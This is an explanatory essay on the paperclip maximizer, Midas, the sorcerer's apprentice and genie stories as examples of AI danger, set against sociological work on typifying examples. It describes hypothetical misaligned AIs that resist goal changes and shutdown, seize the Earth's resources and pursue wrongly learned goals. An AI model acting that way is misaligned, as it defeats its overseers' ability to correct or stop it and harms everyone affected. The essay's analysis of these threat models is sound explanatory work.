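# The paperclip maximizer, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice as examples of AI danger

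## What is a typifying example, and how can an imagined case serve as one?

The paperclip maximizer, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice are short stories that researchers, journalists and campaigners use to explain how an artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm that nobody intended. A machine built to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, a king whose touch turns things to gold cannot eat, and an apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. For about two decades, many people have first encountered the idea of dangerous AI through one of these stories. A typifying example is sociologists' term for a single case that comes to stand for a whole problem. Sociologists have studied such examples since the 1980s, mostly in debates about crime, poverty and child welfare.

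### How a condition becomes a problem

Most of this work belongs to a school called constructionism. In the opening chapter of Best and Harris's *Making Sense of Social Problems* (2013), Scott Harris points out that the commonsense definition of a social problem, a condition that harms a large number of people, leaves open how many people make a large number and who decides what counts as harm. Constructionists say instead that a social problem exists once somebody notices a situation, finds it troubling and tells others. The same situation can become different problems depending on how people interpret it. People who see public drunkenness as a sin will recommend prayer, while those who see it as a crime will recommend prison and those who see it as an illness will recommend treatment.

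Constructionists call every assertion about a social problem a claim, whoever makes it, and the word implies neither belief nor disbelief. *Constructing a Social Problem*, an Open Oregon textbook chapter, raises the obvious objection that a child who dies of malnutrition has suffered whether or not anyone made a claim about it. Harris would accept this, since he writes that temperatures may rise before anyone notices. Constructionists separate two questions that people tend to confuse, whether a danger is real and how people came to picture it as they do. The separation is useful with AI because a person can think the paperclip story is a poor picture of the danger and still think the danger is real.

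### What goes into a claim

The sociologist Joel Best supplied the usual vocabulary for analyzing claims. He defines a claim as an argument that some troubling condition needs action, and a claims-maker as the person or group who makes it. Best (1994), in *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, an article first printed in 1987, borrowed three terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Grounds are statements of fact about the condition, such as that it exists, what kind of problem it is, and how many people suffer from it. Warrants are the values that make those facts matter, such as the belief that a child's life is invaluable. Conclusions are the calls for action. Someone who accepts the grounds and shares the values will often feel that the conclusion follows, so the way the claims-maker presents the grounds matters a great deal.

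The textbook chapter *Making Social Problems* draws on Best's later work to describe a common way of presenting a social problem. The claims-maker describes the problem through a recognizable type of case, with a victim and a villain, gives it a name, and adds a statistic, preferably a very large one.

A typifying example usually comes before any general account of the problem. In *Images of Issues* (2017), a collection he edited, Best describes a front-page newspaper story on a gang program that began with an unrepentant eleven-year-old. The reporter did not call the child typical, and even suggested that this might be the worst case. Readers still had that child in mind before they learned anything about gangs in general. In another chapter, John M. Johnson examined all the stories on child abuse and neglect that two Phoenix newspapers printed between 1948 and 1980. Of the 623 he found,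 436 were mainly about an individual case.

Cases that people retell are seldom typical. As Best (2021) points out in *Everyday Arguments*, people come home and talk about the driver who ran a red light, not the ones who stopped. Such cases can lead people to overlook statistics that anyone could look up. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado, American commentators spoke of an epidemic of school violence. Best (2004) notes in *More Damned Lies and Statistics* that violent deaths at schools had in fact fallen, from an average of 48 a year in the mid-1990s to 32 a year in the period that included Columbine.

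An example also suggests what to do about a problem. Activists who want more services for homeless people might introduce reporters to a homeless mother whose husband lost his job when a factory closed. Politicians who want new powers to institutionalize the mentally ill might point to a violent homeless man who frightens passersby. Both people may exist, but the policies their cases seem to support have almost nothing in common.

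### The missing children

Best developed his scheme by studying an American campaign of the early 1980s. Around 1981, campaigners began to use the term "missing children" for three groups that had previously been treated separately: runaways, children taken by one parent from the other, and the small number of children kidnapped by strangers.

The examples came from a few terrible cases. Six-year-old Etan Patz disappeared in New York in 1979. Adam Walsh, also six, vanished from a Florida department store in 1981, and his remains were found some weeks later. Two Iowa newspaper boys disappeared, one in 1982 and the other in 1984. Wodda (2018), in *Stranger Danger!*, contrasts the coverage of these cases with that of Atlanta, where someone was murdering Black children and teenagers in the same years. The national media noticed the Atlanta cases only after fourteen young people had disappeared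 and thirteen of them had been found dead. So the scale of the harm was not what made a case into the example.

Campaigners then said that nearly two million children went missing each year and that strangers kidnapped 50,000 of them. The larger figure covered every kind of missing child, most of them nothing like Adam Walsh, but a listener with his story in mind could easily think it counted children like him. Opinion polls found that most people did believe strangers were behind the majority of disappearances. Organizations could gain from this confusion. According to Best, Child Find, the oldest of the missing-children groups, found it useful to link its cause to the sympathy people felt for parents whose children strangers had taken.

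The warrants needed little argument, since hardly anyone disputes that children are blameless and precious. People quickly acted on the conclusions. Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984 and set up a national center, dairies printed photographs of missing children on milk cartons, and toy stores gave out advice on preventing abduction.

Then people began to count. By September 1985, the *Los Angeles Times* (1985) reported, Child Find had dropped the figure of 50,000 for one of fewer than 600, and the FBI had 67 cases on file for 1984. The fullest early count is the Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention's *Missing, Abducted, Runaway, and Thrownaway Children in America*, for which researchers telephoned almost 35,000 households and searched police records in 21 counties. They estimated the following numbers for 1988, and warned against adding them up:

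| Kind of case | Children in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Runaways | 450,700 |
| Lost, injured or otherwise missing | 438,200 |
| Abducted by a family member | 354,100 |
| Thrown out or abandoned | 127,100 |
| "Stereotypical kidnappings" by a stranger | 200–300 |

The last row covers what most people mean by kidnapping: a stranger keeps the child overnight, takes the child fifty miles or more, demands a ransom, kills the child, or intends to keep the child for good. The campaigners' figure of 50,000 was about two hundred times the number in that row. Part of the disagreement was over definitions. In many states, forcing a child to move even a short distance counts as abduction, and this happens in many sexual assaults. On that definition the police knew of 3,200 to 4,600 cases, still less than a tenth of the campaigners' figure. The researchers suspected that even this count was too low, because victims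 of such assaults often don't report them.

When Adam Walsh is the example of a missing child, the cause of the disappearance is a predator, the villain is an adult stranger, and the remedy is photographs, warnings and police. Best (1990), in *Threatened Children*, saw the campaign as the clearest instance of a wider shift, in which reformers had come to think of children as the victims of adult deviants. If the campaign had chosen a custody dispute instead, the cause would have been a broken marriage and the person at fault most often a father. In half of such cases the other parent knew, most of the time, where the child was, so a family court might have helped more than photographs on milk cartons. If the campaign had chosen a runaway, the missing child would have been a teenager who had usually gone to a friend's or relative's house, and there would perhaps have been no villain.

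The same pattern appeared twenty years later. Muschert, Young-Spillers and Carr (2006), in *“Smart” Policy Decisions to Combat a Social Problem*, examined a year of *New York Times* coverage starting in June 2002, when a man took Elizabeth Smart from her bedroom in Utah. The newspaper reported 22 abductions, of which at least 13 were stereotypical kidnappings and only one was by a relative. The Smart case took up 680 of the 1,045 paragraphs. In national data from the late 1990s, relatives committed about four in five abductions, and roughly one in a thousand was a stereotypical kidnapping. In 2002 and 2003, states rushed to adopt AMBER plans, which use broadcasters and highway signs to alert the public to an abducted child. Four states had a plan before 2002, 28 more adopted one that year, and another 14 did so the next year.

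Muschert and his co-authors conclude that policymakers responded to the horror story and ignored the research. Their evidence is the timing and the official justifications, which cite the murder of one girl, Amber Hagerman, but never the national figures. This evidence is suggestive, but some states might have adopted the plans anyway, since the first dates from 1997. Frequency may also be the wrong test. Most family abductions in 1988 lasted between two days and a week, and in one percent of them or fewer the child was still away at the time of the survey. A stranger who intends to kill is a much graver threat, and a rare event can deserve a great deal of attention if it is bad enough. People who warn of catastrophe from AI rely on this reasoning. An unusual example does harm instead by misleading people about how the harm happens and who causes it, and therefore about what would prevent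 it.

### Four questions for a story

The case raises four questions: what goes wrong, who is at fault, who is hurt, and what remedy the example implies. The answers depend on one another. In the missing children example, once the culprit is a father and not a stranger, the remedy moves from the police to the courts. All four questions are therefore worth asking even of a story that seems to be about only one.

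They carry over to AI with little change, but the question of fault becomes harder. The blame in a story may fall on the machine, the person who gave it a task, the company that built it, or nobody, and each answer points toward a different remedy. For example, people might decide not to build a machine they think would be wicked, but accept one that is dangerous only when its owner is careless, provided that owners take more care.

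The AI stories are unusual, though, because the typifying example of a social problem is ordinarily a real event that happened to a real person. In *Judging Victims*, a study of movements against rape, battering and sexual abuse, Dunn (2010) finds victims so central that claims-making is hard to imagine without them. The victims also have to seem blameless, because audiences withdraw their sympathy from anyone who seems to have brought the harm on themselves. The paperclip maximizer story has no victim of this kind, since the machine kills everyone and there is no particular person to mourn or picture. The catastrophe has not happened, and the people who tell the story don't claim that it has.

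Nothing in the sociology rules out an imagined case. The standard constructionist definition refers to claims about "putative conditions," meaning alleged ones, and an alleged condition may lie in the future. Best, discussing legends about kidnappings in shopping malls or deadly gang initiations, remarks that a compelling example "need not even be true." But such legends persuade because people believe they happened. An openly invented story has to persuade differently, more like a philosopher's thought experiment, in which the listener accepts that nothing of the sort has happened and asks only whether each step could follow from the one before.

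Best's remedy for a misleading example is to look up the statistics. This worked for missing children because researchers could use a telephone survey to find out what the ordinary case was like. No survey can count catastrophes that haven't happened, so a critic of the AI stories has to ask whether the reasoning behind them holds and whether the smaller failures of existing systems resemble them.

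Someone who invents a case can also choose the culprit, the victim and the ending. The missing-children campaigners could choose among real cases, but they could not decide who had taken Adam Walsh. When a case is invented, the audience may not be able to tell which details the argument depends on and which only make the story more vivid.

### Misalignment and its two kinds

All these stories are meant to illustrate misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends that its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which the system does what a malicious person wants, and from an ordinary breakdown, in which it pursues nothing at all. The more extreme stories also assume a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A system with modest abilities can also be misaligned, but with limited effects.

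Researchers distinguish two ways misalignment can arise. One is a misspecified goal, also called outer misalignment, in which people give the system the wrong objective. For example, a company might want satisfied customers but train its chatbot to keep them talking for as long as possible. If the chatbot becomes tiresome and clingy, it is doing what the company trained it to do.

The other is a wrongly learned goal, or inner misalignment, which can occur even when the objective is good. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behavior line by line. They adjust it repeatedly so that it scores better on the objective, but more than one aim can earn the same score. Imagine a delivery robot that is rewarded for reaching the mailroom, in a set of buildings where the mailroom door always happens to be red. It may learn to find the mailroom or to find red doors, and nobody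 can tell which as long as it stays in those buildings. In a new building where the boiler room has a red door, it could deliver the mail there. Rewriting the objective would not help, because the objective was already right. The developers would have to change the training, perhaps by adding some buildings where the mailroom door is blue.

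## Where did the paperclip maximizer come from, and what was it meant to show?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom each have a claim to inventing the paperclip maximizer, and they give different accounts of how a machine might end up with such a goal. Each man's oldest surviving text that mentions such a machine dates from 2003. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000. Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who was at Oxford in 2003.

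### Two texts from 2003

The two men had met on the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists. Its prominent members also included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to *A double feature on the Extropians*. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers some 130,000 messages by about 2,000 people, on subjects from Mars to cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

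An important part of the story appeared there in March 1999, four years before the paperclips did. In a thread headed *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a member named Billy Brown doubted that a vastly capable AI would care about anything as mundane as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why it wouldn't, and replied that if the AI was even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could be dead, unless people had made sure that the AI was ethical.

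Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in passing on the list on March 11, 2003, in an argument about hostile AIs. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips." He added that this goal seems stupid to people only because they judge it with the whole of human morality. Elsewhere in the thread he gave the example of AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which he considered superhumanly effective, permanently hostile and not sentient. He did not present the paperclips as a new idea or explain how a machine might come to have that goal.

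Bostrom (2003) used the example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany. He first used it to warn readers not to assume that a superintelligence would have human motives. It might be content to serve humanity and have no wish to rebel. Or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible," and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, he described how such a machine might be built by accident. A well-meaning team of programmers creating a superintelligence might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system," and it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

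Bostrom still thought people should develop superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. Adam Walsh's case had seemed to show Americans what to do about missing children, but the paperclip example, at least in 2003, did not imply that people should stop or even slow down.

### Who had the idea first

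Yudkowsky's message appeared more than four months before Bostrom's paper, but scholars usually submit conference papers long before the conference, so Bostrom may have written his before March. He cites Yudkowsky for an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement, and for the idea that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, but he credits nobody for the paperclips. The example may have been his own, or it may already have been a familiar joke among people he knew, too slight to need a credit.

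Yudkowsky has cautiously claimed to have come up with the idea. The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris asked him about it in an interview that MIRI published in 2018 as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," but added that it could still be Bostrom. He had asked someone to search the archive of the mailing list where the idea probably started, and they had found no mention of paperclips before his.

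In February 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message of his. He remembered writing about an AI that escapes its makers' control and ends up with a goal that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips happen to satisfy most efficiently. No one appears to have collected the money. A later search of the Extropians archive and of SL4, a list he started in 2000, found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. The search was not exhaustive, however. It dated the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, but Yudkowsky had been arguing about them there that February.

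On the surviving evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to mention a machine devoted to paperclips, and Bostrom was the first to describe what it would do to the world. An older message could turn up, and the two may well have discussed the idea privately.

### A mistake or a random draw

In Bostrom's paper, the programmers are at fault because they design the goal badly. Readers usually take this to mean that the goal was misspecified, and his remedy fits that reading because he wants designers to choose the top goal with the utmost care and make it philanthropic. But nobody in the paper owns a paperclip factory or asks for paperclips, which are what the mistake happens to produce.

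Yudkowsky gave Harris a different account. He said the example began as a reply to somebody who thought people had no business constraining minds smarter than their own, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky answered that he was worried about an AI with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and an AI with one acts to make the score as high as it can.

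The function is random only in that nobody chose it. In this account, it is a wrongly learned goal, a scoring rule that gave acceptable results in the laboratory. Once the AI is powerful enough to rearrange matter freely, it looks for whatever earns the highest score per gram, which may look nothing like what its makers had in mind. The delivery robot that learned to look for red doors has a mild form of this fault. If it came to value red doors for their own sake and had enough power, it might stop delivering mail and make as many red doors as it could, each as small as possible.

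In a longer written version, Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory trying to teach its research AI to obey orders safely. The AI seems to be learning, but the staff patch only the bad behavior they notice, so the plans they miss survive.

He complained to Harris that people had turned this into a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He said the first AI that powerful would come from a research laboratory, where the people "are not dumb enough to tell their AI to make paperclips." He thought choosing a wiser goal would not be enough, because it is technically difficult to get an AI to have any particular goal and keep it.

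Yudkowsky's emails from around 2003 only partly support this account. In a May 2003 email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he told a critic that the scary part was somebody "getting the definitions *wrong*," so that the AI would not do what they thought it would. That sounds like a misspecified goal. In the same email he feared that people might create an AI through sheer computing power without understanding it, which is closer to what he told Harris. In February 2004, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, he wrote that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process," as though a person might build one deliberately. He does not mention a goal drawn at random in either email.

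His memory may still be right, and the missing message might confirm it. But the distinction between the two kinds of misalignment was not yet standard. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" in 2019. In 2003, Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, which assumes that designers could put the goal in directly. Someone who assumes that will see nearly every wrong goal as a designer's mistake.

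### The factory version

In Bostrom's best-known telling, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that manages production in a factory is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, in which an AI fills everything within reach with equipment that serves its goal and destroys humanity's future as a side effect.

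Bostrom explains why asking for fewer paperclips might not work. Suppose the AI's only goal is to make at least one million. If it reasons in probabilities, it may not stop after making a million, because its sensors or memory might be wrong and it can never be completely certain that it has reached the goal. If it is 99.9999 percent sure and cares about nothing else, any action that raises this figure slightly is worth taking, however much it harms everyone else. Making more paperclips is one such action.

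An AI asked for exactly one million paperclips has no reason to make extra ones, but it can still count them again and again, and build better instruments to count them with. Bostrom also considers an AI that settles for a plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95 percent chance of success. He objects that many plans would meet this standard, and the first one the AI thinks of could be one that uses up the planet.

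These additions strengthened the example because the danger no longer depends on somebody carelessly asking for "as many as possible," though it still depends on an AI that gives no weight to anything except its task. Bostrom has made clear that he does not predict a disaster involving actual paperclips. But his 2014 version begins in a factory, where paperclips are a sensible thing to want, so readers can easily take it as a warning to be careful with instructions.

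### From paperclips to squiggles

In October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people who heard the story this way had misunderstood it, and that the lesson they drew was "false and not valuable." By April 2023, editors had changed the entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site he had founded. The older text survives in the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* and in a copy catalogued as *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), which both credit Bostrom with the first description. The newer text also appears on a sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, as *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*.

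A squiggle here is a tiny, pointless arrangement of molecules. The word's advantage is that nobody wants squiggles, so a listener can't suppose that somebody ordered them and has to ask how the machine came to have such a goal.

The revision history of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry shows that editors changed the credit twice, first to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message alone. They also added a historical note, in which they first stated as fact that the intended lesson was about inner alignment and later wrote only that Yudkowsky had since said so. They revised the rest less carefully, so in the revised entry the machine collects squiggles but makes itself more intelligent in order to accumulate paperclips.

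One LessWrong user objected that the edits rewrote history by relabeling old posts and removing from the record the version of the paperclip maximizer that people knew. The two stories illustrate different ideas, and what anyone meant in 2003 is no reason to stop using either.

The objection is right about the history. Bostrom had made public his version, in which programmers make a mistake, by the summer of 2003, and no surviving document shows that he had misheard somebody else's story. The better argument for squiggles is that developers now train their systems, so a story about a wrongly learned goal describes current practice more closely than one about an order to a factory.

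### Why paperclips?

Bostrom's paper gives no explanation for the choice beyond the word "arbitrary." The wiki's editors later explained it by saying that nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, and that its goal has "little apparent danger or emotional load," unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If the machine were trying to win a war, listeners might blame the war. If it were trying to end cancer, which it could do by killing everyone who might get it, they might argue about how much a cure is worth. With paperclips, there is little to distract them from how a harmless goal could lead to such harm.

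Yudkowsky chose paperclips because they are worthless, even to someone with very broad sympathies. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on Arbital, a site that hosted explanations of such ideas, has almost the same definition. The worthlessness matters for the argument he remembered having, because a person who expects superior minds to create superior things can always suppose that a strange product has value people are too limited to see. That is hard to believe about a paperclip.

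People who want to draw attention to a problem usually choose horrifying examples with a villain. The missing-children campaigners chose murdered six-year-olds, and the horror of those cases made people care and gave them somebody to fear. The paperclip story has no such villain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that calling a paperclip maximizer a psychopath would be as odd as calling a nuclear weapon one, since human norms never applied to it. Everyone dies in the story, but the machine that kills them is making an ordinary office item, and people on LessWrong often call it Clippy, after the cartoon paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office.

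The difference makes sense given what each audience doubted. Most people already believed that strangers sometimes kidnap children, and a horrifying case persuaded them that the problem was urgent. Everyone already agrees that human extinction would be bad, but many doubt that a very intelligent machine could have a goal this stupid, and a more gruesome story would not have addressed that doubt. The general answer to it is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The paperclip example was mainly a way to make that thesis vivid.

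### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a similar example with a much more respectable goal, which was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Minsky once suggested that a program designed to do this might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, the machine turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer.

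In Minsky's example, people want exactly what they ask for. A proof is valuable, takes up no room and harms nobody. The harm comes entirely from the means, since the machine would convert the planet only to calculate. This makes the example a purer case than the paperclip maximizer of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. It also doesn't assume that people would give a powerful machine a silly task.

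The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof, which AI helped to find. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026, after working with the company's model, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem," *Understanding AI*, November 2026). By his own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

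This does not refute Minsky, because his example concerns a machine whose only goal is the proof and which is powerful enough to take whatever it wants. Claude, a general-purpose model that works on whatever its users bring to it, showed no sign of being either. The problem also needed far less than a planet's worth of computing. Both Minsky and a skeptic would have expected a safe proof under these conditions, so it can't confirm either view.

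It does count against using the example more literally, as a warning that merely setting a capable machine to work on the hypothesis would be dangerous. Minsky's machine might not have stopped at a proof, either. Bostrom's reasoning about the million paperclips implies that the machine could never completely rule out an error in the proof, and it might seek the Earth's resources to check it again.

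## What do King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie add?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the paperclip maximizer to make a point about AI. King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie are much older stories, which people who worried about machines borrowed. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was using them this way by 1960. Most listeners already know these stories, so they need little explanation. But they differ in who or what is at fault and in how they end, and writers who list them together tend to treat them as one story.

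### The stories in their original form

The best-known ancient version of the Midas story is in the *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem that Ovid finished around AD 8. Midas, a king in what is now Turkey, looks after an elderly companion of the god Bacchus, and Bacchus offers him any gift in return. Midas asks that whatever his body touches should turn to gold. Bacchus agrees, though he is sorry that the king didn't choose something better. Midas is delighted with his golden twigs and apples until dinner, when his bread hardens and his wine turns to liquid gold. He admits he has done wrong and begs for mercy, and Bacchus tells him to wash in a river, which takes the power away. Ovid's Midas survives and has no daughter. Nathaniel Hawthorne added the daughter who turns to gold in his retelling in the 1850s.

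The story of the apprentice goes back to Lucian, a second-century Greek satirist. In his version, a man overhears an Egyptian magician's spell and uses it to make a pestle carry water. Goethe turned the tale into a ballad in 1797. His apprentice, alone in the house, orders an old broom to fetch water for a bath. When the tub is full, he finds he has forgotten the word that stops the broom. He splits it with an axe, and then two brooms carry water. The sorcerer finally comes home and sends the broom back to its corner with a few words. In Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice, the splinters grow into an army of brooms, and Mickey searches the book of spells while the flood spins him around the room.

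"The Monkey's Paw," a horror story that W. W. Jacobs published in 1902, is about an English couple, the Whites, who get a dried paw that grants three wishes from a visiting soldier. A holy man put the spell on it to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it. Mr. White wishes for £200. The next day a man from their son's factory tells them that the machinery has killed their son, and offers them £200. Mrs. White later makes her husband wish their son alive again. That night something knocks at the door, and before she can open it, her husband uses the last wish. She finds nobody outside.

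The genie is a less clear example because the stories differ. In the story of Aladdin, the slave of the lamp does what its owner wants, and the trouble comes when a magician gets the lamp and the slave obeys him just as readily, which is misuse rather than misalignment. The genie who ruins a wish by granting it literally is more common in jokes and folk tales. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells one about three friends stranded on an island. Two of them wish themselves elsewhere, and the third, feeling lonely, wishes the other two were back.

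### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a lecture of December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May, he argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, cited checkers programs that could outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried mainly about machines' speed, because even if people could always work out what a machine had done, they might do so only long after it had finished.

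Wiener illustrated this with the apprentice, who might have drowned before he found the charm if he had needed to look it up in his master's library. He then imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This factory is very similar to Bostrom's paperclip factory, which appeared 54 years later, but it ruins only its owner and does nothing to prevent him from switching it off.

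The factory owner doesn't know that anything is wrong, so better information would save him. Goethe's apprentice can already see the water, but he needs an off switch that he knows how to use.

In his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener retold several of these tales and drew the lesson that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and gives people what they ask for, even when they should have asked for something else. He expected the same of machines that learn. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had made survival part of the definition of victory. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union might be considering using such machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

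One of his tales, "The Fisherman and the Jinni" from the *Arabian Nights*, does not fit the lesson, because nobody in it makes a wish that goes wrong. The jinni has spent so long shut in a jar that he has vowed to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman survives by tricking him back inside. This story about containing a hostile being resembles the robot rebellions of science fiction, which people who tell the Midas story are usually trying to avoid.

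Wiener did not think careful wording would be enough. He argued that people mostly get what they want through feedback, by checking how things are going and making corrections. The danger is greatest when nobody can inspect the result until the machine has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He had less faith in "failsafe" devices, since engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognized. He also thought that weakness had protected people from their own folly, because a vague idea of what they wanted did little harm while they lacked the means to get it.

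### Russell, Walsh and the "King Midas problem"

In November 2014, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the stories a mathematical form in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment in an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI*. Russell (2014) wrote that when a system optimizes something that depends on many variables but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result. He called the genie, the apprentice and Midas versions of this problem: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

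At first, no single story was the main example. Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI* (2015), an account of one of Russell's lectures, mentioned the "sorcerer's apprentice" problem and included the joke that the third wish is always to undo the first two. Midas later became the main example. Heylighen credits the name "King Midas problem" to Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*.

Russell doubts that anyone could word a wish well enough for a very powerful machine, so he rejects the obvious moral of the Midas story, which is to word the wish more carefully. Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, the page for a podcast interview about the book, summarizes his alternative, which is for developers to give up building human goals into computers and have the computers work out those goals by observing how people behave. In the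 book, the machine starts out unsure what people want, so it has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off.

The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh returned to the Midas story in his book *God AI*. Live Science published an extract, *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), on December 5, 2026, with a summary that describes the danger as a poorly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI. In Russell's version, Midas is the designer who writes the objective, but here he could be anyone who types a request. This shifts the blame from the company to its customers and treats two separate faults as one. Developers train a language model on an objective, and users then give it prompts. A bad prompt can do harm even if the training went well, and careful prompting can't repair a badly trained model.

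### Who is at fault, and who puts things right?

The table compares the stories with the factory version of the paperclip maximizer.

| Story | Who sets the goal | What fails | Does the agent understand the wish? | Can anyone stop it? | Who puts things right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | The programmers or factory owners | The goal leaves out everything except paperclips | Probably, but it has no reason to care | No, it resists | Nobody |
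| King Midas (Ovid) | Midas | The wish leaves out food and drink | Bacchus does, and grants it anyway | Yes, by washing in the river | Bacchus, once Midas repents |
| Sorcerer's apprentice (Goethe) | The apprentice | He forgets how to stop the broom | The broom shows no sign of it | Yes, with the right word | The sorcerer |
| Monkey's paw (Jacobs) | Mr. White | The wish leaves out what the money may cost | Unclear | Only with another wish | Mr. White, in part, but his son stays dead |
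| Genie joke | Whoever finds the genie | The wording | Often, but it follows the words | Only if a wish is left | The wisher, or nobody |

The apprentice's fault is a lack of skill. Wanting a bath is sensible, and the sorcerer could have used the same broom to fill one safely. The remedy in the story would therefore be to train beginners or keep them away from the spells. That would suit a technology that already has experts, such as aviation. But nobody has ever controlled a superintelligence, so there is no expert to train beginners or undo their mistakes.

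Midas's spell works exactly as he asked, but he lacks foresight. Ovid gives him a second chance, which writers on AI often leave out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with him starving to death, and Heylighen gives him a miserable and lonely death. More than three centuries before Ovid, Aristotle had already mentioned Midas as a man who could die of hunger amid his wealth. The ending changes the lesson, because Ovid's version suggests that people can recover from a bad wish if somebody is able and willing to reverse it, while the fatal version suggests that they have to get the wish right the first time.

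"The Monkey's Paw" is bleaker still, because the holy man meant the wishes to go badly, so better wording might not have helped. The safest course was to leave the paw in the fire where the soldier had thrown it, but Mr. White pulled it out. Someone who wants to stop the development of powerful AI altogether would find this story more useful than Midas.

Unlike the paperclip story, it also has a particular victim, a young man whose parents mourn him. Midas and the apprentice suffer mainly from their own mistakes, so their stories can seem almost fair. A company that builds a misaligned AI could harm millions of people who never asked for it. Tithonus also suffers for someone else's mistake. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes him as receiving immortality without youth and withering away without dying. In the Greek myth, the goddess of the dawn made the wish for him and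 forgot to mention youth.

Whether the agent understands the wish matters more for AI than for brooms, because a machine that misunderstands what people mean needs better information, while one that understands but doesn't act on it needs a different goal. Heylighen argues that language models are unlike Midas's gift because they have absorbed human values from their training text. He is surely right that such a model, if asked for £200, would know without being told that the person wants their son to live. But this doesn't guarantee that the model would act accordingly, since Bostrom's paperclip maximizer could know it too.

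The wish stories all illustrate a misspecified goal, not a wrongly learned one. Ovid never considers that Bacchus might learn the wrong goal from a wise wish, as the delivery robot learned to look for red doors. Yudkowsky's complaint about the factory version of the paperclip story applies even more strongly to Midas and the genie, because the wording of the wish is the only danger in those stories.

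### Gold and food

A small example makes Russell's point about omitted variables exact. Suppose Midas divides ten units of effort between gold and food, and his welfare is the amount of gold multiplied by the amount of food, so that neither is any good without the other. He does best by splitting his effort evenly, which gives a welfare of 5 × 5 = 25.

Now suppose a machine makes the decision, and its objective counts gold alone. The machine has nothing against food. But every unit that goes to food could have gone to gold, so it moves all ten units to gold, and Midas's welfare is 10 × 0 = 0. If he begins with two units of gold, things go as follows:

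| Gold (all that the objective counts) | Food | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
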